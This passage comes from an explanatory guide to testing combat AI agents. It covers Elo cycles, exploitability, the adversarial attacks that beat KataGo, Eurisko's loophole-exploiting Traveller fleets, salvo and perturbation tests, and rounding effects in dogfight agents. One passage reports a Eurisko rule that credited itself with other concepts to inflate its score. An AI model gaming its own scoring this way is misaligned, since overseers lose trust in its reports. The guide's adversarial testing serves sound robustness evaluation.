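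Larger samples can mislead too. To choose which version of PHANG-MAN to enter, Lockheed's team flew 300 fights with each of 13 versions and picked the one with the best margin, 134 more wins than losses. Another version had a margin of 126. If the fights were independent, chance alone would produce differences of up to about 38 between two equally good versions, so the test couldn't show which of these two was better. Luck is also likely to have inflated the winner's score, because it was the highest of 13. New fights flown after the choice would give a fairer estimate of the winner's strength.

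### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Elo gives every player a single rating. If A is rated 241 points above B, and B is 241 above C, then A is 482 above C and should beat it about 94% of the time. This kind of ranking fails for rock-paper-scissors, where each move beats one of the others and loses to the other, and it may fail for air combat too.

Suppose agent A attacks head-on. Agent B breaks off early to look for a better position, and usually dies before it finds one. Agent C has learned to sidestep a head-on attack and come out behind the attacker, but is poor at everything else. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 80% of fights. If each agent plays the others equally often, all three get the same Elo rating, which predicts a 50% win rate in every pairing instead of the actual 80% for the stronger agent.

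An average over opponents then depends on which opponents are included. In a field of eight, if six of A's seven opponents fly like B and one flies like C, A wins 71% of its fights and looks like the champion. If one flies like B and six fly like C, the same A wins 29%.

Lockheed's results show hints of this. Pope and colleagues found that the performance of their flying policies depended on the starting position and the opponent, and that no policy was best in every case. Against the most aggressive versions of the full agent, the conservative shooter won an average of 28 fights in 100 and the aggressive shooter won 19. Against the most defensive versions, each won about 22. These results don't show a full cycle, but testing against only defensive opponents would have hidden the difference between the two policies.

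The team's choice of test opponents had a more serious consequence. The version it entered had won 191 fights and lost 57 against the three opponents in its final test, but then lost to Heron 4–16. The team had picked the three because they resembled earlier versions of its rivals' agents. But all three were Lockheed's own, and their training rewards, like PHANG-MAN's, gave them little reason to press a head-on attack to the end, so the test was unlikely to reveal that PHANG-MAN couldn't cope with an opponent that pressed such an attack.

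In more recent air-combat research, too, the average win rate can depend on the mix of enemy behaviour. *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (2025) reports that its agents won 80% of battles between teams of ten, against enemies that chose to attack 40% of the time, to manoeuvre for position 40% of the time and to flee 20% of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that the enemies used only one of these behaviours in each battle, and that the agents won 95% of battles against attackers, 85% against enemies seeking position and 40% against enemies that fled. The average would be 80%. If 20% of battles were instead against attackers, 20% against position-seekers and 60% against fleeing enemies, the same agents would win 60%.

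Publishing a grid of every agent's win rate against every other lets readers weight the opponents as they choose and look for cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *AgilePE* (2026), which trains drones to chase and evade each other, includes such a grid for successive versions of its policies. A grid still covers only the opponents that were tested.

### Training an opponent to beat the frozen agent

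Exploitability measures what happens against the worst possible opponent. Let u(β, π) be the average score that an opponent β gets against the agent's policy π, and let v be the value of the game, the score that a player can guarantee with perfect play. Then

exploitability of π = max over β of u(β, π) − v

When both sides have the same aircraft and equal chances at the start, v is ½, and an agent that nobody can beat more than half the time has an exploitability of zero. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock has the maximum exploitability, ½, even if it has earned a high Elo rating by beating many scissors players.

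Nobody can check every possible opponent in a game as complicated as a dogfight, but an evaluator can freeze the agent and train a new opponent solely to beat it. If that opponent wins 90% of the time, exploitability is at least 0.4, and it may be higher because a better-trained opponent might win more often. A low figure is much weaker evidence, since the opponent's training may have failed.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this test to agents for a two-player game. It freezes the version with the highest Elo rating from each training method, then trains a challenger against it until the challenger stops improving. Against the agent trained with IPPO, a standard method, the challenger succeeded 96% of the time on one side of the game and 91% on the other. Training against a varied population generally produced agents that were harder to exploit than one pretrained alone, but a high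 rating did not guarantee that an agent was hard to exploit.

### The attacks on Go programs

The best-known attacks of this kind were in the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, which had learned mostly by playing itself. They trained an adversary in games against a copy of KataGo that was frozen, so only the adversary learned. The adversary began with random play and faced early, weak versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones as it improved. It could also query the frozen copy for KataGo's response to a move.

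Wang and colleagues' first adversary got the Go program KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. The researchers then blocked this tactic and trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. This adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and its training used less than 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

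This adversary was terrible at Go, and amateurs could beat it. Yet it beat KataGo, which beats the best professionals, and Elo can't represent a cycle like this. KataGo's training had not converged on a strategy that nobody can exploit, although an idealised form of self-play does in theory. Before this work, it was reasonable to think that such cycles fade as players get better, and that millions of games of self-play would reveal a program's worst weaknesses.

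Several teams have since tried to repair the weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each repaired program. KataGo's developer had already tried the simplest defence, adding ring positions to the program's training games. The defended program never lost to the original adversary. But after further training, with 8% of the computing used to train the defended program, the adversary won 92% of games with a slight variation on the same trick.

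Tseng and colleagues then alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program beat every adversary from earlier rounds, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the effort used to train the program, won 81% of games against it. Another, trained with 26% of that effort, won 90%, but only 42% when the program searched 65,536 positions before each move. The last defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but the resulting program also lost to ring attacks.

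Three of the intermediate programs in the nine rounds looked unusually hard to beat. The last adversary easily beat all three programs, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the adversaries trained against them had got stuck. An evaluator who had trained only one adversary per program might have declared any of the three secure.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the older type of network with transformer layers, which cut the attack's probability of success from 70% to 24% on 24 games that the original adversary had already played. This is real progress at recognising rings of stones, but KataGo's added training positions also stopped the original adversary, and a retrained adversary then beat KataGo. KataGo now uses transformers too, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that the new network misreads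 fewer complicated fights, but greater strength in ordinary play doesn't show whether a newly trained adversary could beat it.

### Has anyone done this for air combat?

Researchers in air combat and drone pursuit have trained agents against varied opponents. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains its agents first against simple scripted enemies, then through self-play, and finally in a league where they face a randomly chosen opponent in each fight. In *AgilePE*, drones trained by plain self-play stayed at a win rate of about 50%, apparently because they forgot how to beat earlier styles, while drones trained against a growing pool of old opponents kept those skills.

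*Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) comes closer to an exploitability test. In each generation, the method measures how the current drone does against every frozen opponent so far, uses the results to pick a mixture of opponents, trains a new drone to beat that mixture and adds it to the collection. But the method is meant to build a better agent, and a drone trained to beat a mixture may miss a weakness specific to one member. An exploitability test would need a final round in which a new opponent trains only against the finished agent.

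Few published air-combat results seem to include this last round. DARPA's tournament had no such round, since each team built its agent to beat the whole field. Heron's league of 102 opponents may have made Falco harder to exploit, but KataGo's history is a reason not to assume it did.

The extra computing needed looks modest. Falco trained for about five weeks, so a successful attack that took between 5% and 14% as much computing, as several of the Go attacks did, would need two to five days on the same machines. Nobody knows whether those proportions apply to dogfights, which are continuous and in which small control errors matter much more than in a board game.

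Exploitability is best read as a measure of how badly an agent could do against an enemy who studies it, alongside the ordinary win rate against enemies who don't. The test can seem unfair, because the Go adversaries played an enormous number of games against an exact copy of their target, which an enemy air force would rarely have. But an enemy might capture a copy or build an imitation. Wang and colleagues also found that their adversary beat other Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry out the ring attack unaided.

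### A minimum test

A credible test needs several kinds of opponent, because each can reveal a different fault. The numbers below are a reasonable starting point for a one-on-one dogfight.

| Opponents | What they test | Fights |
|---|---|---|
| A straight-flying target and two or three scripted opponents | Basic flying, aiming and hard-deck losses | 100 each |
| At least five learned agents from other teams, none of them used in training | Unfamiliar styles, and cycles among them | 1,000 each |
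| At least three opponents trained only to beat the frozen agent, each from a different random start | Exploitability | 1,000 each |
| At least 12 pilots | People who adapt | 3 each, or more |

The evaluator should state how much computing the specially trained opponents used, as a share of the agent's own training. Their failure to exploit the agent means little if they trained for no more than an hour. Training three such opponents separately also reduces the risk that the agent looks safe only because a single opponent got stuck.

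Starting positions should include advantage, disadvantage and neutral geometry in roughly equal numbers. Lockheed's team used 50 scenarios and flew each one twice, with the two agents swapping places, so that neither benefited from a better starting position. On that design, 1,000 fights require 500 positions, which the evaluator should generate afresh so that no agent has trained on them. The evaluator should also search for the positions where the agent does worst. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for such positions directly and runs quickly because it does not train an opponent. Results from those positions should be reported separately, because mixing them into the average would make the win rate meaningless.

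The number of fights follows from the precision that the decision requires. For n independent fights, the 95% margin on a win rate near 50% is about

± 1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

or 10 percentage points for 100 fights, 3 for 1,000 and 1 for 10,000. Ju and colleagues played 2,000 games per comparison in Go and got margins of about 2 points. Fixing the number in advance matters as well, since an evaluator who stops as soon as the favourite is ahead will overstate its lead. Swapped fights from the same position are not independent, so the interval should come from the 500 pair averages.

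Human pilots are the hardest opponents to test against, because nobody can fly 1,000 fights. To show with 95% confidence that an agent wins more than 90% of the time, it would have to win all of 36 independent fights, and for 99% it would have to win all of 368. Twelve pilots flying three fights each would make up the 36, but fights by the same pilot are not independent, so it is safer to count each pilot once. If the agent won its series against all 12, the lower confidence limit would be 74%, meaning that it would probably beat at least about three-quarters of similar pilots in such a series. At least a few of the pilots should also fly a much longer series over several days, with recordings of their earlier fights to study, to see whether the agent's win rate falls as they learn.

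The published result should give wins, losses and draws against each opponent, with an uncertainty interval for each, and the lowest win rate next to the average. It should also include the agent's version and the hardware it ran on. If the team chose that version from several candidates, the figures should come from fights flown after the choice.

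## Testing tacticians in fleet and naval engagements

A dogfight tests how well an agent flies an aircraft that somebody else designed. In a fleet engagement, the choice of ships can settle the result before anyone fires, so a program that searches through possible fleets can win without making any decisions in battle. The best-known example is Eurisko, a program by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat, which designed the winning fleets in the 1981 and 1982 US national tournaments of the science-fiction game Traveller. The ships were starships, although people often retell the story as one about naval warfare, and the game's fleet battles work much like a naval wargame.

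### The tournament game

Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes more than 100 pages of rules on what a ship could carry and the trade-offs of each choice. For example, thicker armour made a ship heavier and less agile, and a stronger engine needed more fuel. A ship had about 50 settings with roughly ten values each, which allowed something like 10⁵⁰ designs for a single ship. The player also had to decide how many ships of each design to build.

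Players had much less to decide once the shooting started. They put some ships in a battle line, where they could fire and be fired at, and kept the rest in reserve. In *Eurisko and TCS*, an online discussion in which Traveller players try to reconstruct the tournaments, one contributor reduces each round to two choices, the range and which ships to put in the line, though another thinks these are harder than he makes them sound. Lenat calls most of the battles "tactically trivial". The tournament was mainly a test of fleet design, which suited a program that could fight thousands of practice battles.

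### How Eurisko searched

Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, from general ones such as "weapon" and "agility" to particular devices such as the meson gun. Eurisko stored each concept as a record, with a score from 0 to 1,000 for its usefulness. Lenat also supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. Most human entrants would bring similar fleets, and the game's designers had concluded from a computer model that the best possible fleet was about 20 giant ships.

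Eurisko altered this fleet, threw out changes that broke the rules, and fought the new version against the old one in simulation. After each battle, it compared the winner with the loser and wrote several candidate design rules that would each have favoured the winner. It checked these against records of earlier battles. If more than one candidate survived, it built fleets that followed one candidate and broke the others, and fought again. When the results formed a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, it kept all the candidates at a slightly lower score and tried a very different design next.

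The energy gun's usefulness score, for example, fell from 500 to 100 over dozens of simulated battles, because the gun couldn't hurt a ship with enough armour and almost every ship came to carry that much. Eurisko misread why the ships lost, attributing the losses to the gun's inability to hit anything at long range, but Lenat thought the resulting rule was a good one anyway.

Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports a total of some 10,000 battles, each lasting between two and 30 minutes. Lenat reports 1,300 hours of computing by 1983, which would average about eight minutes a battle and so fits Johnson's range. The search gradually moved towards more and smaller ships with thicker armour, and away from big guns. It also produced a general rule that the best value for almost any setting was close to the extreme but not quite at it. For example, the final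 fleet had 96 ships out of a permitted 100.

### The fleet of 1981

The game's magazine printed the winning fleet. Munn, Clark and colleagues, in *HG Starships*, reproduce the list in a 1995 exchange between players, and collins355, in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, posted a version on which other players have commented. Between them they suggest a purpose for most of the ships:

| Class | Number | Likely purpose |
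|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | Main battle line, with heavy armour and many small missile batteries |
| Garter | 4 | Tankers, to satisfy the tournament's refuelling rule |
| Cisor | 4 | Meson guns, which could get through the heaviest armour |
| Queller | 3 | One huge accelerator gun each, for hitting small, agile ships |
| Wasp | 7 | Very hard to hit, so able to hold the line alone |
| Bee | 3 | Small fighters |

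The 75 identical ships made up about four-fifths of the fleet's listed cost. They were hollowed-out asteroids, cheap to build and slow. Each carried a laser that was useless as a weapon. Lenat says it was there to absorb damage. One of the players in *HG Starships* suspects this worked because the rules let the defender choose which weapon a hit knocked out, so a cheap gun that nobody needed could be lost instead of a good one.

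Eurisko also exploited the rule for crew casualties. A hit on the crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 people to 100 or from 82 to 10. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them crews of 101, so the first crew hit killed one person and left the ship fully manned.

The Wasp came from an accident in one simulated battle, when a lifeboat was the last survivor of its fleet and the enemy could not hit it, round after round. A ship like that could hold the line by itself while the rest of the fleet withdrew, repaired its damage and came back. Eurisko then looked for a way to destroy such a ship, in case an opponent had the same idea, and came up with the accelerator ship.

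Kenneth Hagler, another player in *HG Starships*, points out a flaw in the fleet that the tournament never tested. None of the ships could travel between stars without external fuel tanks. An enemy could shoot off the tanks, withdraw, and wait 30 days for the whole fleet to run out of power. Scoring ended with the battle, much as the AlphaDogfight simulator stopped at the kill, so this weakness did not count against the fleet.

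Lenat conceded that little of this would apply to real naval design. He had set out to win the tournament, and he thought it helped that Eurisko had no common sense about ships. Human entrants designed fleets that would be sensible in reality, as the people who wrote the rules had expected.

### What the first battle depended on

The tournament had six rounds, and only the first battle seems to have been fought almost to the end. Eurisko's 96 ships faced 20 large ones. The first exchange of fire left Eurisko with 81 ships and its opponent with 15, and the second left them with 70 and 11. After four exchanges Eurisko had lost 50 ships and destroyed 19, and the next exchange destroyed the last enemy ship.

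These numbers fit quite well with a simple model in which each ship sinks enemy ships at a constant rate. In the first exchange, each large ship sank an average of 0.75 of Eurisko's ships, while each of Eurisko's sank about 0.05 large ships. At those rates, the second exchange also leaves Eurisko with 70 ships against 11. After four exchanges the model gives 56 against 4, but Lenat reports 46 against 1, so the later fighting was more destructive than the model predicts. Accumulating damage on both sides might explain the difference.

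With constant rates, a fleet's strength is its kill rate per ship multiplied by the square of its number of ships. This is Lanchester's square law, named after the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, and Pete credits it for the fleet's success. For the first battle it gives

Eurisko: (5/96) × 96² = 480
Opponent: (15/20) × 20² = 300

Eurisko's advantage came from having many ships. A gun that can destroy a ship in one shot is wasted on a cheap one when 95 others remain. But the margin of victory depended on the game's hit and damage tables. If Eurisko's opening volley had sunk three ships instead of five, its fleet's strength would have been 288, and it would have narrowly lost.

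The other five wins are less informative. Lenat says the second opponent did some calculations and resigned before firing, and later ones gave up during the first or second exchange. The finalist had also built slow, heavily armoured ships with few big guns. Lenat told him that if Eurisko's fleet began to lose, it would leave one unhittable ship in the line, repair the others and start again, as often as necessary, and the finalist surrendered without a fight.

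That match would have been the best test of the main design, because it was the only one against a similar fleet, but the threat of endless repairs decided it. A contributor to *Eurisko and TCS* estimates that two fleets of Eurisko-class ships would reach a stalemate after about 65 rounds, with repairs keeping pace with damage. Another says the fleet was good against big-gun ships but that fighters and small frigates could beat it. The tournament was single-elimination, so players who lost could not return with those ships.

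### The new rules of 1982

The following year, the organisers banned repairs during the tournament battles, which made the unhittable ship almost pointless. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, mentions two more changes. Fighters could no longer carry their own launching equipment and throw it away, a trick that had saved the cost of a carrier. Damaged warships could no longer swap places instantly with armed tankers from the reserve.

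Lenat told Johnson that the final rules appeared only a week or so before the tournament. In 1981 that would not have been long enough to find a winning fleet. By 1982 Eurisko had general design rules, including the one about nearly extreme values, and these still worked after many of its specific designs became illegal. The new fleet was very different, made up mostly of fast, unarmoured ships, and it won again.

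The second win is better evidence of learning than the first, because a fleet built only around the 1981 loopholes would have failed. But the evidence covers only one change of rules in one game. Lenat had also had a year to think about the game, so he carried lessons over as well as the program.

The new rules also had loopholes. In one, according to Lenat, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it would not reduce the fleet's overall agility. That makes sense if a fleet is only as agile as its least agile ship. For example, if a hit cuts one of ten ships from an agility of 6 to 2, the whole fleet's agility falls to 2, then returns to 6 once the damaged ship sinks. A real commander could leave the ship behind and would have to think about the people aboard, but the game penalised only the loss of the ship, which was already damaged.

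Some players doubt that this happened as told. One reply to Pete says that the published rules contain no way to scuttle a ship, so there must have been a special tournament rule or a referee's decision. Pete had found no list of the 1982 fleet that would help settle the question. Lenat's papers don't say that self-sinking ships decided any match, though popular versions claim that Eurisko won the second tournament by sinking its own ships. He credits the win in the 1982 final to a ship with massive weapons and practically no defence, whose presence made the opponent resign.

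Eurisko did not compete in 1983. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers had threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won again.

### Conflicting accounts of the armour

Johnson describes the 1981 ships as slow and clumsy because of their heavy armour. Gladwell (2009), in *How David Beats Goliath*, quotes Lenat remembering a huge number of small ships with powerful weapons but "absolutely no defense and no mobility". A Hacker News commenter, jonoff, compared the two passages and concluded that either Lenat had forgotten the strategy or the earlier article was wrong.

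The earlier article was right about the 1981 fleet. Both the published list and Lenat's 1983 paper describe its 75 main ships as heavily armoured. The confusion probably comes from the paper's description of the 1982 ships, which had no armour but were very fast. The 2009 version seems to combine the 1982 fleet's lack of armour with the 1981 fleet's slowness, and it matches neither fleet.

Even the 1983 paper differs from the list in places. Lenat calls the unhittable small ship unarmoured and purely defensive, but in the list the Wasp has a missile bay and the same armour rating as the main ships. To study a surprising win, an evaluator needs the exact design and the battle log, because memories and summaries lose the details a loophole depends on.

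### How much of the win belonged to the program

Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and said neither could have won alone. Every morning he reviewed the night's results, deleted design rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs and identified most of them as valuable. He identified the rest, and caught mistakes that would have wasted a lot of computing time.

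Johnson describes a run of Eurisko in which a newly created rule's usefulness score kept rising although the rule did nothing useful. The rule searched for the most highly rated new concepts and entered its own name as their creator. Eurisko's designer noticed because he was reading the output. The program's internal scoring had the same weakness as a badly shaped reward in reinforcement learning.

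The 60/40 split is an impression, since Lenat never reported what the program would have entered without his morning reviews. Sceptics credit the program with much less than 40%. One contributor to *Eurisko and TCS* thinks Lenat more likely had help from an enthusiastic games club than built a real AI. He offers no evidence for the club, and Lenat says nobody connected with the program had played the game or seen it played before the first tournament.

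A stronger objection is that Eurisko's elaborate machinery may have been unnecessary. Another player suggests that a program that randomly changed a fleet, ran repeated simulations and kept the winners would probably beat any fleet people designed by hand in 1981. If he is right, the tournaments show that a fast computer could beat opponents using pencils and calculators, but they show very little about programs that discover their own rules of thumb.

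For about 40 years nobody could test this, because Lenat kept the code private. Mark Clark writes in *HG Starships* that the magazine's report confirmed the fleet and the win but did not mention a computer. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes how White_Flame found Lenat's files in a public Stanford archive in November 2023, after his death had ended their password protection. The files included Eurisko and some material related to Traveller. In *EURISKO*, seveno4 then published a version that runs on modern computers, but its instructions don't cover the fleet game. A 2024 forum post, *eurisko lives*, says the people working on the code had promised to release the Traveller material later.

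The recovered Stanford files show that Eurisko was a real program, but not how the fleets came about. Lenat did the fleet work on Xerox machines, so the files may not include the version he used. With a working copy of the Traveller part, researchers could run a simple, fair test by giving Eurisko and a plain random search the same starting fleet and 10,000 battles each, allowing no human review, and seeing which one's fleet wins.

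### The salvo equation

Lenat wrote that a program experimenting in a simulator that follows Newton's physics can rediscover Newton's mechanics but never relativity. Even a very simple simulator of modern naval combat contains numbers that nobody knows well, and a win can depend on any one of them.

The standard simple model is the salvo equation, which Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, published in 1995. Lanchester's law suits gunfire that wears a fleet down gradually. Missiles arrive in a burst, and the defenders either stop them or don't. For one salvo,

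losses = (shots landed by attackers − shots stopped by defenders) / hits needed per ship

"Shots landed" here means missiles that would hit if nothing stopped them. Losses can't fall below zero or exceed the number of ships present.

Suppose attackers fire 12 accurate missiles at three ships, and one hit is enough to disable a ship. If each ship can stop three missiles, the defenders stop nine. Three get through, and the equation gives

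(12 − 9) / 1 = 3

so all three ships are lost. If each ship can stop four, the defenders stop all 12 and lose nothing. One more interception per ship separates a perfect defence from the destruction of the whole force.

The equation makes this change more abrupt than it would be in reality, because it assumes that the defenders stop a fixed number of missiles and never waste a shot on one that somebody else has dealt with. Suppose instead that four missiles head for each ship and the defence stops each missile with probability p, independently of the others. A ship survives only if the defence stops all four, so the average loss is

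3 × (1 − p⁴)

At p = 0.75, which is three out of four on average, the defenders lose about two ships. They lose one at 0.9 and about half a ship at 0.95. Losses no longer drop all at once as p rises, but they still fall steeply in the range where the defence works fairly well.

Suppose two fleets each have three ships, each ship fires four accurate missiles, and both sides fire at the same moment. If the simulator lets each Blue ship stop four missiles and each Red ship only three, Blue sinks all three enemy ships and loses none. An agent commanding Blue would win every fight, but so would a one-line program that fired everything at once. If the designer swapped the two numbers, Red would always win. If every ship could stop only three missiles, all six would be lost, unless one side found the other first and fired before it could reply. The result would then depend on how the simulator handles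 radar and scouting.

The right number of interceptions depends on the enemy's missiles and decoys, the weather and how alert the crew is. Trials against target drones only partly reproduce these conditions, so a navy can't look up the number in advance.

### Learning agents that command many units

A fleet also gives a learning agent far more to control than a single aircraft does. If each ship can move in six directions, ten ships have about 60 million possible combinations of moves at every step. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024), a doctoral dissertation at the Naval Postgraduate School, addresses this problem of scale. Black trained his agents in Atlatl, a combat simulation that is not specifically naval, so the results are relevant to commanding many units but don't cover missile defence.

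In his first experiment, each agent received a view centred on its own position, in which distant units counted for less. He compared this with the usual view of the whole board in equal detail at several levels of complexity, with 100,000 games for each agent at each level, and the local view worked better. A second approach kept several specialised models and chose among them during the game, much as the selector in Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent chose among three ways of flying.

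The third was a hybrid in which reinforcement learning trained a manager to make the high-level decisions and hand-written scripts carried them out. Black reports that this improved performance and reliability. He then replaced the scripts with learning at every level, so that a commander directed managers, who directed operators. This design was the most ambitious and the closest to a military chain of command, but it did not improve performance in the first tests. One plausible reason is that each level has to learn to use the level below, so a weakness at the bottom affects every level above it. The hybrid also has an advantage for a navy because people can read and check its scripts.

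Black's 100,000 games per agent give precise scores, but all the games use one simulator with one set of parameter values. The salvo equation shows how changing one of those values could reverse the ranking of two fleet commanders.

Suppose the agent has 24 accurate missiles and faces two separate groups of three ships, and must commit all of them before seeing any results. A bold policy fires 12 at each group, while a cautious one fires all 24 at a single group.

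| | Each ship stops three | Each ship stops four |
|---|---|---|
| Bold policy: 12 missiles at each group | 6 ships sunk | 0 ships sunk |
| Cautious policy: 24 missiles at one group | 3 ships sunk | 3 ships sunk |

An agent trained in a simulator where ships stop three missiles will learn the bold policy, because it sinks twice as many ships as the cautious one. More training only makes the agent follow that policy more consistently. Against ships that stop four missiles, it uses up every missile and sinks nothing. If three and four are the only possibilities, the cautious policy sinks more ships on average whenever four is more likely. The agent can't learn this if all its training fights used three.

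## Checking how far a result depends on the simulator

An evaluator can expose a weakness like the bold missile policy's before any real fight, by freezing the agent, changing one number in the simulator and running the same fights again. This is a perturbation test. If J(π, ξ) is the average score of policy π in a simulator with settings ξ, then the loss from changing the settings from ξ₀ to ξ is

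J(π, ξ₀) − J(π, ξ)

with the same π in both terms. The agent must not train in the changed simulator, because it could learn to cope with the change and hide how much its first result depended on the old setting.

If changing a simulator setting lowers the agent's win rate only slightly, the setting can be somewhat wrong without undermining the result. If the drop is large, the evaluator needs to find the setting's true value before trusting the win rate. Which side the change affects also matters. If both aircraft get worse sensors, the agent may still win 80% of fights even though both fly badly. Giving the worse sensors to the agent alone shows how much it relied on good ones.

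### Sensor errors, missing data and delay

An obvious first test for the AlphaDogfight agents, which had perfect information, is to add sensor error. The weapon cone extended 1 degree either side of the nose, which is only about 9 ft at 500 ft, the range where damage was highest. If an agent's estimate of the opponent's position were 9 ft off to one side, it could aim exactly at that estimate and do no damage. If an agent's performance collapses under errors of this size, its tactic works only with near-perfect tracking.

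*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example of realistic sensor noise. Its simulator adds random errors to every sensor, typically 0.6 degrees for roll and pitch, nearly 6 degrees for heading and 2 metres per second for airspeed. Errors that change at every step partly average out, so an evaluator should also test a constant error, such as a radar that always points half a degree too far left.

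Real sensors also fail. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, by the US Air Force test pilot Search (2025), mentions warning receivers that report nonexistent threats and infrared cameras that lose a target when it barely stands out against the sky. Without GPS, an aircraft's estimate of its own position can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more, which is about 400 ft over a five-minute fight. That error would ruin a gun attack based on coordinates relayed by a teammate, but it wouldn't matter much to a fighter tracking its opponent with its own radar. An agent that fails when data briefly disappear probably has no memory of where the opponent was heading.

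It is hard to predict which fault will reduce performance most. *Learning to Fly* (2026) tested drones that follow a target by camera. Noise in the camera data cut the reward of two learned policies by 25% and 27%, and that of two conventional controllers by 37% and 39%. Intermittent loss of the picture had little effect on any of them.

Delay has a similar effect to a position error, because the agent acts on out-of-date information. If the direction to the opponent is changing at 20 degrees per second, a delay of 50 milliseconds leaves the nose 1 degree behind, at the edge of the cone. A frozen agent trained without delay won't aim ahead to compensate. If its win rate collapses, it was winning through quick, fine corrections. The win rate of an agent that gets behind its opponent and stays there should fall much less.

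### Putting the agent in a different aircraft

In August 2026 Sun and Tan published a test of this kind in their simulator, BVR Sim. They trained an agent only in the F-16, froze it, and had it fight one-on-one in five aircraft against a fixed scripted opponent, with 960 fights for each combination. A conventional controller carries out the agent's choices of heading, altitude and speed, and it needs different settings for each type of aircraft. Sun and Tan ran the fights once with the correct settings and once with the F-16's settings in every aircraft. They also give win rates for a rule-based pilot.

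| Aircraft | Agent, F-16 controller settings | Agent, correct settings | Rule-based pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 53.1% | 52.8% | 31.9% |
| F-15 | 24.9% | 47.4% | 3.8% |
| F/A-18 | 1.9% | 22.0% | 11.4% |
| F-22 | 0.0% | 80.1% | 44.3% |
| F-4N | 26.0% | 32.5% | 8.8% |

The two F-16 results come from the same conditions, so the 0.3-point gap between them is due to chance. With 960 fights, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 3 points.

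The F-22 result is the most striking, because the same frozen policy went from no wins to an 80% win rate when only the controller settings changed. Its tactics were evidently usable in the F-22, but a controller tuned for the F-16 couldn't make the aircraft carry them out. An evaluator who had run only the test with the F-16 settings would probably have blamed the tactics. Sun and Tan report only win rates, so it isn't clear whether the badly controlled F-22 crashed, was shot down or never managed to attack.

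The agent won 80% in the F-22, more than in the F-16 it trained in. The rule-based pilot also won more often in the F-22, so at least part of the gain probably comes from the aircraft, and the 80% doesn't mean that the agent flies the F-22 better. In the F/A-18, the agent won only 22% even with the correct settings, but the rule-based pilot did badly there too.

These figures come from an old experiment, and Sun and Tan could recover only the totals. They therefore treat the results as evidence about controllers, not as a comparison of training methods, which would need several separately trained agents. At least one figure can't be exact, since 22.00% of 960 fights would be 211.2 wins, but an error that small hardly matters next to a jump from 0% to 80%.

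### Changing the weapon and the starting positions

If a tactic stops working under a different weapon model, it was fitted to a particular number. Sun and Tan give an example of how much such a number can matter. They simulated an AIM-120 missile fired from 16 nautical miles at an F-16 flying straight, and changed only the guidance method. The missile arrived after 28 seconds instead of 36, at Mach 1.71 instead of 1.35. A target flying at 250 metres per second covers 2 kilometres in those eight seconds. An agent that had learned to turn away at the last safe moment against the slower missile would turn too late against the faster one. This is a single case whose original trajectory data no longer exist, and Sun and Tan offer it only as a rough check.

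The AlphaDogfight final would be a good candidate for a weapon test. Falco seems to have gained its advantage over PHANG-MAN between 800 and 500 ft in each head-on pass. If the simulator stopped counting damage at 800 ft instead of 500 ft, neither agent could score in that range. Rerunning the 20 fights with both agents frozen would show how much of the 16–4 result depended on where the designers put the inner edge of the cone.

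Starting an agent from new positions tests whether it has learned to fight or has memorised a routine. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) found an example of such memorisation in a drone-racing policy trained on a single track. When they added a gate on the path the drone was already following, it crashed, although it could have flown through the gate without changing course. Pope and colleagues recognised this risk in their own work and added random noise to the competition's starting positions when training later versions of PHANG-MAN. For an agent that has always started at a head-on merge, a simple first test would be to move the opponent a few hundred feet to one side.

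### How a rounding error changed who won

Lockheed Martin's agent sometimes won a fight on one type of graphics processor and lost it on another, because its outputs differed by about one part in a million. The difference appeared even when the network, inputs and software container were the same. Pope and colleagues suspect that the processors round numbers differently but did not confirm it.

A difference that small doesn't matter in a single control movement, but it puts the aircraft in a slightly different place, which changes the agent's next observation. This happened 50 times per simulated second. If, for illustration, the gap between the two flights doubled every second, it would grow about a millionfold in 20 seconds. By then one aircraft might be pointing at the target while the other was pointing just off it.

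The team's solution was to truncate the agent's inputs and actions, cutting off their later digits. Keeping two decimal places turns outputs of 0.427351 and 0.427352 into 0.42, so both processors send the aircraft the same command and the flights do not diverge. All the policies in the final version trained with truncated numbers, so they learned to fly with the coarser controls.

Truncation doesn't remove every mismatch. Outputs of 0.4299997 and 0.4300004 become 0.42 and 0.43, which are much further apart. If the outputs are spread evenly, two values a millionth apart will fall on opposite sides of a cut-off about once in 10,000 times. With four controls set 50 times a second, that is roughly one mismatch every 50 seconds. Many short fights would therefore have none.

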